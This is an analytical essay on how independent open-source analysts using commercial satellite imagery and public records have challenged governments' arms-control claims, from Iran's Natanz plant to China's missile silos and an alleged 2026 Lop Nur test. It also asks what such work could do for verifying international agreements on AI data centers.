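Two days after the Washington Post reported the Yumen field, Hu Xijin, editor of the Communist Party's nationalist newspaper Global Times, replied in *WashPost-quoted researcher amateur to say suspected silos are for DF-41* (2021). He believed the Post had produced its report "in cooperation with US think tank" to pressure China into making a statement about its nuclear plans and so limit them. He advised the government to neither confirm nor deny such stories. In a social media post quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?*, he described an American official's comment on the silos as part of the same effort.

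Hu offered no evidence that the newspaper, the researchers and the government had worked together. His technical argument was that the DF-41 travels by road and nobody would put a mobile missile in a silo. The Pentagon now thinks the silos hold the DF-31, so Hu may have been right that Lewis had named the wrong missile. But China also carries DF-31s on trucks, so his reasoning was poor. Another Chinese commentator, Zhou Chenming, argued that the sites were too close together to be silos. Both men disputed what the pictures showed, which suggests they didn't expect readers to dismiss American researchers out of hand.

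Müller, a sociologist at Bielefeld University in Germany, argues that people who write about satellites too often portray states and private researchers as opponents, when the two often work together against another state. The Trump administration had claimed that China was rapidly expanding its arsenal, and Lewis says he asked Eveleth to check a "rumor that has been going around Washington" to that effect. The discoveries supported the administration's claim without the government having to release any of its own images. Müller concludes that the United States prompted the search and in part outsourced it.

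The analysts depend on one side for more than their leads. Many of them live in Western countries, and the researchers who studied Yumen and Hami relied on images from two American companies, Planet and Maxar. Müller finds that commercial satellite companies have exposed Russian activity in the war in Ukraine but usually not Ukrainian activity, and that they often have contracts with Western governments. Kruczek (2026) reports in *When Washington Closes the Shutter* that Planet agreed in April 2026 to withhold images of the Middle East indefinitely at the US government's request. Governments also pay for some outside research, as Britain did for Open Nuclear Network's study of test sites.

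Analysts also move between government and outside work. Ashdown describes some who learn their trade in government and then join a nonprofit or start a consultancy, and others who go back and forth. Some do not claim to be neutral. *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* (2019), a Defense One article that welcomes the outside nuclear trackers, says some of them have "a mission to protect the United States and reduce global nuclear risks". A Chinese official could quote that line as evidence of bias.

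Ashdown notes that outside analysts mostly set their own tasks. If nearly all of them choose to look at China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, their findings can all be true and still expose only one side's violations. A government they target would have good reason to oppose giving those findings any formal role in a treaty, even if it accepted every picture as genuine. This is a better argument than Hu's because it doesn't require anyone to have lied or conspired.

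Analysts who take their leads from officials are also worth less as a second opinion. Suppose the outsiders in the invented example report whatever buildings the intelligence agency hints at. They will wrongly flag the same 360 buildings, and 18 percent of their reports will be correct, the same share as the agency's, so an official who hears both learns no more than from hearing one.

At Yumen, though, the lead was a rumor that the images could have disproved, and the Federation had already found silos under construction at Jilantai. Müller's evidence that Washington influenced where people looked does not show that it also influenced what they found.

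Official replies from China and Russia have also disputed what others concluded from satellite images, rather than who the analysts were. In January 2022 Fu Cong, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, would not confirm the silos. He said that nobody should estimate the size of China's nuclear force from satellite photos, as Moritsugu (2022) reports in *China denies US report it’s rapidly growing its nuclear arms*. The same month Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, denied any plan to invade Ukraine, and Russia maintained that the satellite pictures of its troops showed only exercises. Russia's denial was false, but officials evidently thought that disputing the pictures would serve them better than attacking the people who had published them. After the invasion, Russia restricted what its own media could report about the war, which blocks the third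 of Müller's routes whoever the analysts are.

The field is also not wholly Western. Eveleth and Pavel Podvig, who began his career at an arms control center in Moscow, wrote a chapter on open-source data for *Exploring Options for Missile Verification* (2023), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

For AI, the analysts' choice of targets may even favor China. The best-known public project is a database of large data centers that the research group Epoch AI builds from satellite images and permits. It began by tracking mainly American sites. In Memphis, pictures from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines at a data center where the company xAI had been offered permits for 15. Beijing would find it hard to portray such work as an American effort against China. If both countries had declared their data centers under a treaty, American researchers might spend much of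 their time exposing problems at American companies.

### What nobody outside can see

James Cameron, a historian of arms control at the University of Oslo, doubted in *China's Silos* (2021) that better open-source work would settle the argument about China's silos. He pointed out that images of the silos could not show whether each one would get a missile, and called the dispute over whether China was engaged in a buildup or a shell game "simply unresolvable on the basis of current publicly available evidence".

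Cameron compares it with the American debate in the 1970s over whether Soviet missiles were accurate enough to destroy American ones in their silos. Even with all their secret sources, intelligence analysts could not measure Soviet accuracy well. They concluded that the Soviet Union would have a significant first-strike ability by the early 1980s, but later research in Soviet documents suggests that its missiles were not accurate enough until the end of the Cold War. A more trustworthy analyst could not have corrected the error, because the necessary measurement did not exist. The estimate of how many Chinese silos hold missiles likewise came from the Pentagon, as the Arms Control Association reported, and not from outside analysts.

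Data centers are harder to identify from satellite images than missile silos, because a building full of AI chips may look much like one that stores company email. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI policy, argued that such images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a building contains, what type they are or how much power they draw.

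Heim also coauthored Baker and colleagues' study, which lists satellite images and open-source information among 15 supplementary ways to verify an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues classed a method as supplementary if it was too limited to complete any of the main verification tasks, or if a state could clearly evade it even when inspectors used it well. Satellite images can still make cheating harder. A state that puts a data center underwater to avoid them may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build there, and someone at that company may reveal the project. The state could instead build underground or disguise the building, but that would probably cost more and involve more people than building in the open. Baker and colleagues also see a direct use for outside work in picking suspicious sites for inspectors to visit.

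Analysts have answered some of Heim and Pilz's doubts since 2024. Epoch AI, which released its database in November 2025, estimates how much power a whole data center site can use by counting the cooling units outside. Its estimates for xAI's Memphis site ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the published figure of 300. Outside analysts can now estimate a site's power, but only within a wide range.

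The number and type of chips still come mostly from other sources. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry in the database in which the analysts conclude that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips are running at one site. They based this on turbines that looked connected and on earlier posts by Elon Musk, xAI's founder. A state that is hiding a data center will not publish such posts. The Federation defends the use of satellite images against Heim and Pilz, but it also says the images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch.

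In the invented example, suppose the official trusts the outside analysts completely. They report every building with heavy-duty cooling and its own electrical substation. All 100 undeclared data centers have both, but so do 20 percent of the 900 other buildings, such as factories and ordinary data centers. The analysts will therefore report 280 buildings, of which 100, or 36 percent, are undeclared data centers. Even if the analysts are perfectly honest, that percentage won't rise unless someone finds a feature that the other buildings lack or goes inside the buildings.

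Most detailed proposals for AI agreements therefore rely on access. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They describe one scheme that would do what satellites cannot, by putting special-purpose verification hardware inside data centers and running the necessary tests in private at another data center that both sides had checked.

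Some arms control researchers would rely more on remote monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would verify nuclear limits by remote sensing instead of on-site inspections. This could work well for missiles, because a state can open a silo lid when a satellite is due to pass over. It would work less well for AI, because even if a data center's roof were removed, a satellite would see rows of racks but not what the chips in them were doing.

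Trust still matters even if outsiders can see very little. A lead is useful only if somebody follows it up, and a state that has to admit inspectors will ask why they chose that building. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. Such leads can evidently start an investigation, but they also let the accused state complain that inspectors are working for a rival. If outside analysts can supply a similar lead with evidence that everyone can examine, inspectors may find it easier to justify the visit.

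### Four questions that divide the views

If open evidence is more credible than an intelligence agency's claims, the record of past challenges should include governments that gave researchers a real answer after brushing off the same charge from an agency. China's silence about its missile silos cannot settle this, because it has too many possible explanations. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025), China's defense ministry did not explicitly deny the silos when the Pentagon described them in 2023, but accused the Pentagon of sensationalizing "the nonexistent". Some analysts think Beijing wanted the world to find the silo fields. Cases in which outside analysts were wrong also matter, because a government that has been falsely accused has a reason to distrust the next charge.

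Whether a skeptical government can repeat the work depends on who controls the data. The first analyst's nationality matters much less if the government can get equally sharp images and equally complete trade data from suppliers it trusts. But if the only good data come from American companies that withhold them when Washington asks, Hu's suspicion has some basis even when the researchers are honest.

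A third disagreement is about how much of a country's computing power outsiders can see. At the Chinese silo fields, analysts could count every silo. In November 2025 the sites in Epoch AI's database held an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch had started with some of the largest sites and was still adding more, so the other 85 percent was not necessarily hidden. But while most chips are unaccounted for, they could include an undeclared stock, and a public finding about one building would be weak evidence of whether a declaration was complete.

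The remaining question is whether anyone has to act on a finding. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, so a state could no longer safely stay silent. If inspectors had to investigate any finding that met a fixed standard of evidence, the analyst's reputation would matter less than the quality of the images. If only governments could lodge a challenge, researchers would first have to persuade one to adopt their finding, and the accused state would again be responding to a rival.

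## Past challenges by outsiders, whether they were right and how the accused replied

Outside analysts have challenged governments for more than 20 years, and several of the disputes are now old enough to judge. In five of the seven cases below, outsiders or scientists made the accusation. In the other two, about a Syrian factory and a Chinese nuclear test site, officials made the accusation and outsiders checked it. Two of the seven accusations were wrong, and one is unresolved.

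### Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, 2002

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington about two secret nuclear sites. Its *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) places one near Natanz and the other at Arak, both in central Iran. The group's spokesman said that a front company ran the Natanz project disguised as an effort to stop the spread of desert, according to the Wisconsin Project (2003), an American organization that tracks weapons programs. The exiles believed that the Natanz plant would make fuel for reactors.

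The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington nonprofit, used the exiles' descriptions to find both sites and bought commercial satellite images of them. That December Albright and Hinderstein (2002), in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, reported that Arak appeared to be a plant for making heavy water, which some reactors need. They thought Natanz was possibly a uranium enrichment plant, most likely using gas centrifuges, and not the fuel factory the exiles had described, because the buildings did not look like one. That was a more serious charge, because enrichment can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. The analysis also relied on confidential sources, so nobody else could have repeated all of it.

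The outsiders were right about Natanz. IAEA inspectors determined that it was an enrichment plant, as the Institute for Science and International Security later recounted. By February 2003 Iran had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in a pilot plant, and it intended to put over 50,000 centrifuges in a commercial plant at the same site. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) reports that the IAEA considered the machines sophisticated and the result of a large, expensive effort.

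Iran acknowledged that both sites were nuclear but said its program was strictly civilian, the Arms Control Association reported. It could also argue that building them broke no rule. Its agreement with the IAEA did not require Iran to let inspectors into a new facility until six months before nuclear material arrived. Many other governments had accepted a stricter rule and reported facilities before starting construction, but Iran had refused. The images therefore revealed a plant that Iran had not declared, but they did not prove that its declaration was incomplete under the rules it had accepted.

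Iran then made several concessions. On February 9, 2003, President Mohammad Khatami described in a televised speech the facilities Iran was building or running to produce reactor fuel. The head of the IAEA visited Natanz later that month, and Iran accepted the stricter rule. Further inspections revealed that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it. Its declaration had been incomplete all along because it omitted this uranium, which no satellite could have seen.

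The images were only partly responsible for this. The IAEA had already asked to visit, and in September 2002, three months before the images appeared, Iran told the agency's annual conference that it planned to build fuel facilities. The images' clearest effect was that American officials could now discuss the plant without exposing their own sources, as happened later with the Chinese silo fields. On the day of the exiles' press conference, a State Department spokesman had declined to comment because the matter involved intelligence. On December 13, a day after CNN broadcast the images, his colleague Richard Boucher said that Iran had "been caught constructing a secret underground site", as the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* records. American officials also said the pictures reinforced their fear of a secret weapons program, according to VOA's *State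 Department* (2002), and Iran continued to deny that it had one.

### The Georgetown estimate of 3,000 Chinese warheads, 2011

In late 2011 American newspapers reported that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, about 12 times the usual estimate of 250. The figure came from Philip Karber, a former senior Pentagon official, and his students at Georgetown University, who had studied the tunnels where China hides missiles. Their study was unpublished but had circulated among US defense officials, according to VOA's *US Experts Question Report on China Nuclear Arsenal*.

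The tunnels were real, and Karber's critics never disputed them. But a tunnel's length shows only how much it could hold. A better check is whether China had enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for 3,000 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* estimates that this many would need 9 to 12 tons of weapon-grade plutonium and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium, or 3 to 4 kg and 15 to 25 kg per warhead. At the same rates, 250 warheads would need at most 1 ton of plutonium and about 6 tons of uranium. The Federation knew of no public evidence that China had produced anywhere near the amounts needed for 3,000.

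Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American nonprofit, traced Karber's warhead figure to an article in the Hong Kong magazine *The Trend*. According to Seed Daily, Karber maintained that the figure came from an official Chinese document. Jeffrey Lewis, who later helped find the silos at Yumen, wrote on his blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) that all of Karber's sources on plutonium and uranium production went back to a message that an "internet troll" had posted to a discussion group in the mid-1990s. Zhang argued in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that China had a few hundred weapons and had dug the tunnels so that this small force could survive a first strike.

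Karber's estimate was far too high. Fifteen years later, after the fastest nuclear expansion in its history, China has about 620 warheads, roughly a fifth of his figure.

Beijing could not disprove the inflated estimate without revealing the size of its arsenal, which it kept secret. American researchers corrected the estimate instead. Their correction is some evidence against the view that such researchers work for one side, since a larger Chinese arsenal would have suited the Pentagon. But officials saw the study before most experts could examine its sources. Karber worked at a university and used material that others could in principle obtain, yet until he published it, his audience had to take his conclusion on trust, as it would with an intelligence report.

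### A suspected enrichment plant in Syria, 2011

Officials made a different mistake in Syria, where Israeli aircraft had destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in 2007. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reported that, from 2009, IAEA experts studying aerial photographs thought a factory at Hasakah, in northern Syria, resembled a centrifuge plant that Libya had once planned.

On November 1, 2011, the Associated Press (2011) made public the suspicion that Syria had built the factory for centrifuges and later dropped the plan. Officials told its reporters that the buildings closely matched a design that A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment program and sold its technology abroad, had provided to Libya. The IAEA also had letters between Khan and a Syrian official who had proposed scientific cooperation and a visit to Khan's laboratories. The Associated Press also reported that the factory by then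 appeared to spin cotton and that investigators had found no sign of nuclear work there.

Lewis posted a link to the spinning company's website on his blog. A reader commented that the mill had once used East German machines and that Germans should be able to check this. Paul-Anton Krüger, a reporter at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, telephoned manufacturers whose logos appeared on machines in the website's photographs. A representative of one recalled installing equipment there in 2003 as the old East German machines were being scrapped. Krüger then called the successor of the East German firm that had exported such mills. Its chief executive, Jürgen Grobe, told him that he had built the mill.

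Grobe had supervised the project from 1981 to 1984. Before seeing the satellite image, he correctly described the layout, including a main hall for more than 75,000 spindles and separate stores for cotton, polyester and finished goods. Lewis then obtained a Landsat image from May 1984, in which the mill appears as a faint blue box. He laid it over a recent image, matching the river and roads, and two colleagues agreed that the box was the mill. Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer was in January 1984, when the mill was nearly complete, so its builders could hardly have been following his plans. Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011) set out this evidence within the month.

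The Syrian government played no part in this rebuttal. Evidence from the company's website, a machinery salesman and a German engineer cleared the mill, but it did not clear Syria of building the reactor that Israel had bombed.

Three knowledgeable people told Lewis they had already heard of the Hasakah site. He argues that such private rumors can influence policy more than formal intelligence reports because nobody tests them. In 2005, American officials who expected a North Korean nuclear test told one another about a reviewing stand for spectators, but there was no stand and the alarm was false. The suspicion about Hasakah had circulated among officials for about two years, but it lasted only a few weeks once the public could examine it.

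Outsiders also mistake ordinary buildings for weapons plants. Pabian's review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like a reactor under construction but belonged to a hotel. Hotels and textile mills far outnumber reactors and centrifuge plants, so even a close resemblance is weak evidence. Karber wrongly inferred the number of weapons from the size of the place that might store them. These well-known mistakes can't be used to estimate an error rate for outside analysis, because people forget reports that were wrong about something unimportant. Analysts have worried about the problem too. *Growth of commercial satellite imagery analysis raises ethical challenges* (Puccioni and Ashdown, 2019) describes a July 2019 meeting in Colorado on ethical decisions in the field.

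### Chinese trucks under North Korean missiles, 2012

On April 15, 2012, North Korea paraded six large missiles through Pyongyang on trucks that nobody had seen there before. *That Ain't My Truck* (Lewis, Hanham and Lee, 2014) reports that Chinese bloggers recognized the trucks as a Chinese model. If a Chinese company had supplied missile launchers, it had violated UN sanctions.

The bloggers had identified the manufacturer correctly. Chinese officials first denied that China had exported anything prohibited by UN resolutions or Chinese law. They later said more about the company's role, and China gave the UN panel monitoring the sanctions a document in which the North Korean buyer said it wanted six trucks to carry timber. By China's account, a Chinese company sold the trucks lawfully and North Korea turned them into launchers.

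China had moved from a general denial to a specific explanation that others could examine. It remained unclear whether the company really believed its customer was a forestry business. The first people to identify the trucks were Chinese, so Beijing could not easily dismiss the claim as American propaganda. But the trucks had appeared in a public parade, so Beijing might have had to explain them no matter who noticed first.

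### Detention camps in Xinjiang, from 2018

The accusation that China was holding large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps rested partly on the same methods as the silo discoveries. Shawn Zhang, a Chinese student in Canada, found many of the camps in satellite images. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher, used construction tenders and other documents that Chinese local governments had posted online. Former detainees described what happened inside the camps, which satellite images could not show.

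In August 2018 a Chinese delegation told a UN committee in Geneva that China had no re-education camps. Two months later the regional government rewrote its rules to provide for "vocational training centers" to combat extremism, and officials began to defend them in public. In December 2019 the head of the regional government said all the trainees had graduated. The following year the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, published a list of more than 380 suspected detention sites. Its images showed that some had closed or lost their fences and watchtowers, while others were still growing. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China had arbitrarily detained people on a large scale and might have committed crimes against humanity.

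Beijing also attacked the researchers. Officials pointed out that the Australian institute took money from the US government and arms manufacturers, and in 2021 China imposed sanctions on Zenz. The funding complaint was accurate, since the US State Department had paid for some of the institute's work on Xinjiang. The funding did not affect the images, which anyone could buy, or the tenders, which came from the Chinese authorities. China had stopped denying that the sites existed and now disputed only what they were for.

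### A banned gas from Chinese factories, from 2018

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect that layer, had ended almost all production by 2010. Governments report their production under the treaty, and together they had been reporting almost none for years. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues announced that worldwide emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The increase was too large to come only from old foam and refrigerators, and the measurements pointed to eastern Asia.

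Their finding challenged the completeness of the declared total, although it did not at first identify a country. If that total was correct, much of the new gas should not have existed. In July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, reported that 18 foam makers in 10 Chinese provinces had told its investigators that they used CFC-11. In 2019 another group of scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

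Chinese officials responded to the accusation by promising to investigate, ordering inspections of foam makers across the country and closing illegal producers. They also said the violations they had found were too small to explain the increase. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise, and measurements showed a sharp drop in eastern China.

Montzka and several colleagues worked for the American government, so they were not outside analysts in the sense used here. The Chinese government acted on their findings, but it had little reason to protect the factories, which were breaking Chinese law to save money on a chemical, and acting let it present itself as an enforcer of the treaty. An international fund had also paid China to end its production of such gases, and the treaty's members could keep asking at their regular meetings where the gas was coming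 from. None of this would be true of a secret that the Chinese government considered vital to its defense.

### An alleged Chinese nuclear test, 2026

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China at a disarmament conference in Geneva of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on June 22, 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion 720 km away at Lop Nur, China's old nuclear test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything else, according to *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (Al Arabiya, 2026).

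DiNanno said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. The treaty's monitoring network can identify tests with yields of about 500 tons of TNT or more. In rock like that at Lop Nur, decoupling might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-ton test could look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The network might still record a tremor, but its cause would be hard to determine.

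The CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, said on February 17 that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw gave. They were far below the 500-ton level, and the organization could not determine their cause from those data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors earthquakes and nuclear tests, found a signal at the same time. The mix of waves was consistent with an explosion, but a natural earthquake could produce a similar pattern, especially in the records of a single good station. NORSAR's head of verification, Ben Dando, said there was no "really strong conclusive evidence", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

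Satellite images did not settle whether China had conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared a picture of one tunnel area from March 2020 with another taken three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. China could have used another part of the site, or tested in that tunnel without leaving a visible trace. They also searched public earthquake databases and found no event at Lop Nur that day, but the CTBTO soon disclosed two in the vicinity, so the failed search was poor evidence that nothing had happened.

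The seismologist Ivan Kitov used a more sensitive method. A standard detector flags moments when the ground shakes more than usual. Kitov instead compared the records with the waveforms of 76 earlier events in the region. Two events in nearly the same place produce similar waves, so a known pattern can reveal a signal too weak to stand out from the noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports 30 small events over three days in an area slightly larger than France, 12 of them on June 22. The detections were automatic, and no analyst had yet reviewed them. Two-thirds occurred within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested mining and other industry. Kitov identified none of them as a nuclear test. The result makes the American claim harder to judge, because weak tremors are common in this region.

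*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), takes the accusation more seriously. It calls the evidence inconclusive but argues that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the explosion. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 60 km apart, which does not support a single cavity, although the locations of such weak events are uncertain. SWP also treats a true yield of 200 to 400 tons as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear, but that yield assumes decoupling. Without decoupling, the American estimate is 10 tons, which conventional explosives could also produce.

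China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that American testing would resume, so China's claim about the motive was plausible, but China has offered no detailed account of the tremors. It had earlier declined an American invitation to send observers to the US test site in Nevada. As of early 2026, no other government had confirmed the allegation, according to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute.

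Nobody has the right to inspect Lop Nur either. The test ban treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by nine more countries, including China and the United States. If it were in force, inspectors could ask to see the site based on a signal too weak to prove a violation.

Scientists who study such tests may also face personal risks. China has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has worked on underground nuclear explosions, since November 2024 on spying charges, according to *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026). The detention began 15 months before DiNanno's speech, and there is no reported link between the two.

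### What surveys can measure

Governments rarely explain why they answered one accusation and ignored another, so some researchers have studied how the public reacts to accusations instead. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos introduce their survey experiments with a case from 2018, when President Trump met Kim Jong-un and then said that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, outside researchers published commercial images of 13 hidden missile bases there. The bases did not clearly violate anything Kim had agreed to, so the images embarrassed Trump more than Kim.

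The two researchers found in experiments that such images can strengthen or weaken public belief in a government's claims. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, they add that the images can create pressure for or against confrontation.

These experiments measure the reactions of the public, not those of a rival government. The results fit what happened after the Natanz images, when American officials could publicly make an argument they had been unable to make before. But the results cannot show that Iranian officials believed the Institute for Science and International Security more than they believed the CIA.

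Who makes an accusation seems to matter to people in third countries. In survey experiments in India, South Africa, Turkey and Indonesia, an accusation by the International Criminal Court that Russia had violated international law persuaded some people. The same accusation from the United States failed to persuade, and often backfired. Outside analysts might be more persuasive to these audiences than the US government, if people do not see them as speaking for it.

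### Why some governments acted

The table compares five of the seven accusations, including the unresolved one about Lop Nur. It leaves out the two false ones, about China's tunnels and the Syrian mill, because they show nothing about how a guilty government responds.

| Accusation | First reply | Later response | Who could pursue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | The program is civilian | Admitted inspectors and accepted a stricter reporting rule | IAEA |
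| Trucks in North Korea | No prohibited exports | Provided the buyer's statement | UN sanctions panel |
| CFC-11 | Promised to investigate | Inspected factories and closed illegal producers | Members of the Montreal Protocol |
| Xinjiang camps | No such camps | Called them training centers, said all trainees had graduated | Nobody with a right of entry |
| Lop Nur | Groundless | No detailed explanation | Nobody until the test ban is in force |

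In the first three cases, an international body already had the authority to ask questions, and the accused government gave it access, documents or results. In the last two, no such body could demand entry, and Beijing attacked the accuser's funding or motives, perhaps because it could do so without having to answer further questions.

In four of the cases, the accused could concede what outsiders had seen and still deny wrongdoing. Iran said that Natanz was civilian. China said that the trucks were for timber, that private factories were to blame for the gas, and that the camps were schools. Images often force a government to admit that a building exists, but it can much more easily dispute the building's purpose. A state that can offer an innocent purpose may therefore admit more, though inspectors still have to check whether the explanation is true.

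The accuser's independence explains less about how the accused replied. The Natanz challenge began with exiles hostile to the Iranian government and continued with American researchers who used confidential sources, yet it led to inspections. American government scientists helped to expose the CFC-11 violations, and China acted on them. Governments therefore sometimes respond to accusers connected with a rival. Independence may still matter, since nobody knows what would have happened if the CIA had made the same accusations alone.

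Five cases are weak evidence that having a body to pursue the matter made a difference. If it made none, and three of the five cases had such a body by chance, there would still be a one in ten chance that they were the same three in which the accused acted, since there are ten ways to choose three cases out of five. Comparing the cases on ten unrelated points would therefore produce about one perfect match on average. The gas case also differs from the camps and the alleged test in how much the government had to lose by admitting it, which could explain the difference in response just as well.

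The choice of cases is another source of bias. These cases are famous, often because something happened afterward, while challenges that a government ignored are easy to forget. China is the accused in four of the five, so the pattern may reflect Chinese policy more than the behavior of governments in general. In the five cases, no government dismissed a charge from an intelligence agency and then gave outsiders a substantive answer to it. A fairer test would cover every challenge that one research group published over a fixed period, including those that received no reply, and record what each accused government did next.

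## Who controls the images, the records and the money

The search that found the silos at Yumen depended on images from one American company, Planet. Planet's conduct during the 2026 war with Iran shows how far the US government can influence what outside analysts see.

### Planet's blackout of the Middle East

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Over the next few days, journalists used commercial satellite images, many from Planet, to report things the Pentagon had not. According to *Blind Spots* (2026) in the Columbia Journalism Review, the journalists revealed damage at American bases in the Gulf. They also showed that the United States had probably carried out a strike that killed 175 people at a school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon at first disputed this finding.

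On March 6 Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. The following week it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied troops and civilians. It had consulted experts inside and outside the government, but a spokesperson quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* said no government had required the change.

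On April 4 Planet Labs told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported for Reuters that the hold covered images from March 9 onward and that Planet expected it to last until the war ended. Planet would still release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. Its main American competitor, Vantor (formerly Maxar), told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Vantor was already limiting who could buy images of parts of the region under its own policy, so officials may have seen no need to ask.

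Planet lifted some of the limits in the summer. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on July 5 that the company was restoring its Middle East images, but gaps remained. Four days later the Israeli site MigNews summarized a New York Times investigation in Рудич's *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (2026). According to that summary, blank areas had also appeared over Cyprus, Crete, Djibouti, South Sudan and Edwards Air Force Base in California. On October 6 Apollo Mapping, an American image reseller, told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had shrunk significantly in recent weeks.

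In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, an opinion video that the New York Times published on November 11, Ballinger and Toombs (2026) look back on a blackout of satellite imagery that had lasted "for much of this year". Reports in late November and early December retold the video under headlines that made it seem that Washington had just imposed new limits. One of them, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), adds that Planet had by then partly restored access. Another, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), appeared on December 2 and mentions no later restriction. The new development was that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with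 the government.

Governments and companies had restricted images before. Planet, for example, delayed pictures of Gaza by 30 days during the war there. But Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that studies space policy, thought this was the first time a company had closed off such a large region, and she expected it to set a precedent (Gohd 2026, *'It probably will start a precedent'*).

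The military argument for briefly delaying the release of images is reasonable, because a fresh picture of a base can help an enemy aim. The argument for withholding them indefinitely is much weaker. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center, told CJR that two weeks would have solved the targeting problem. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran had other suppliers.

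A short delay in releasing images affects work on declarations much less than an indefinite hold does. Construction at Yumen had been under way for 15 months when Lewis and Eveleth's find became public, so a 14-day delay would hardly have mattered. An indefinite hold that also covered the archive would have hidden the field for as long as the hold lasted. It would also have prevented the two researchers from going back to older images and correcting the date when construction began.

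### The difference between a request and an order

The US government can legally order some companies to withhold images. Under a 1992 law, every American operator of a commercial imaging satellite needs a license from the Commerce Department. *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the current rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, sorts satellite systems into three tiers. A system belongs in Tier 1 if foreign suppliers offer substantially the same data, in Tier 2 if only other American licensees do, and in Tier 3 if nobody else does.

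The US government can order companies in Tiers 2 and 3 to stop collecting or selling certain images for a time. Tier 1 licenses contain no such condition because customers could buy comparable images abroad. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that American operators gained "a right to sell" any images a customer could get in a foreign country. The comparison with foreign systems includes how often a system photographs the same place, so Planet's near-daily coverage could keep it out of Tier 1 even though foreign companies sell sharper pictures.

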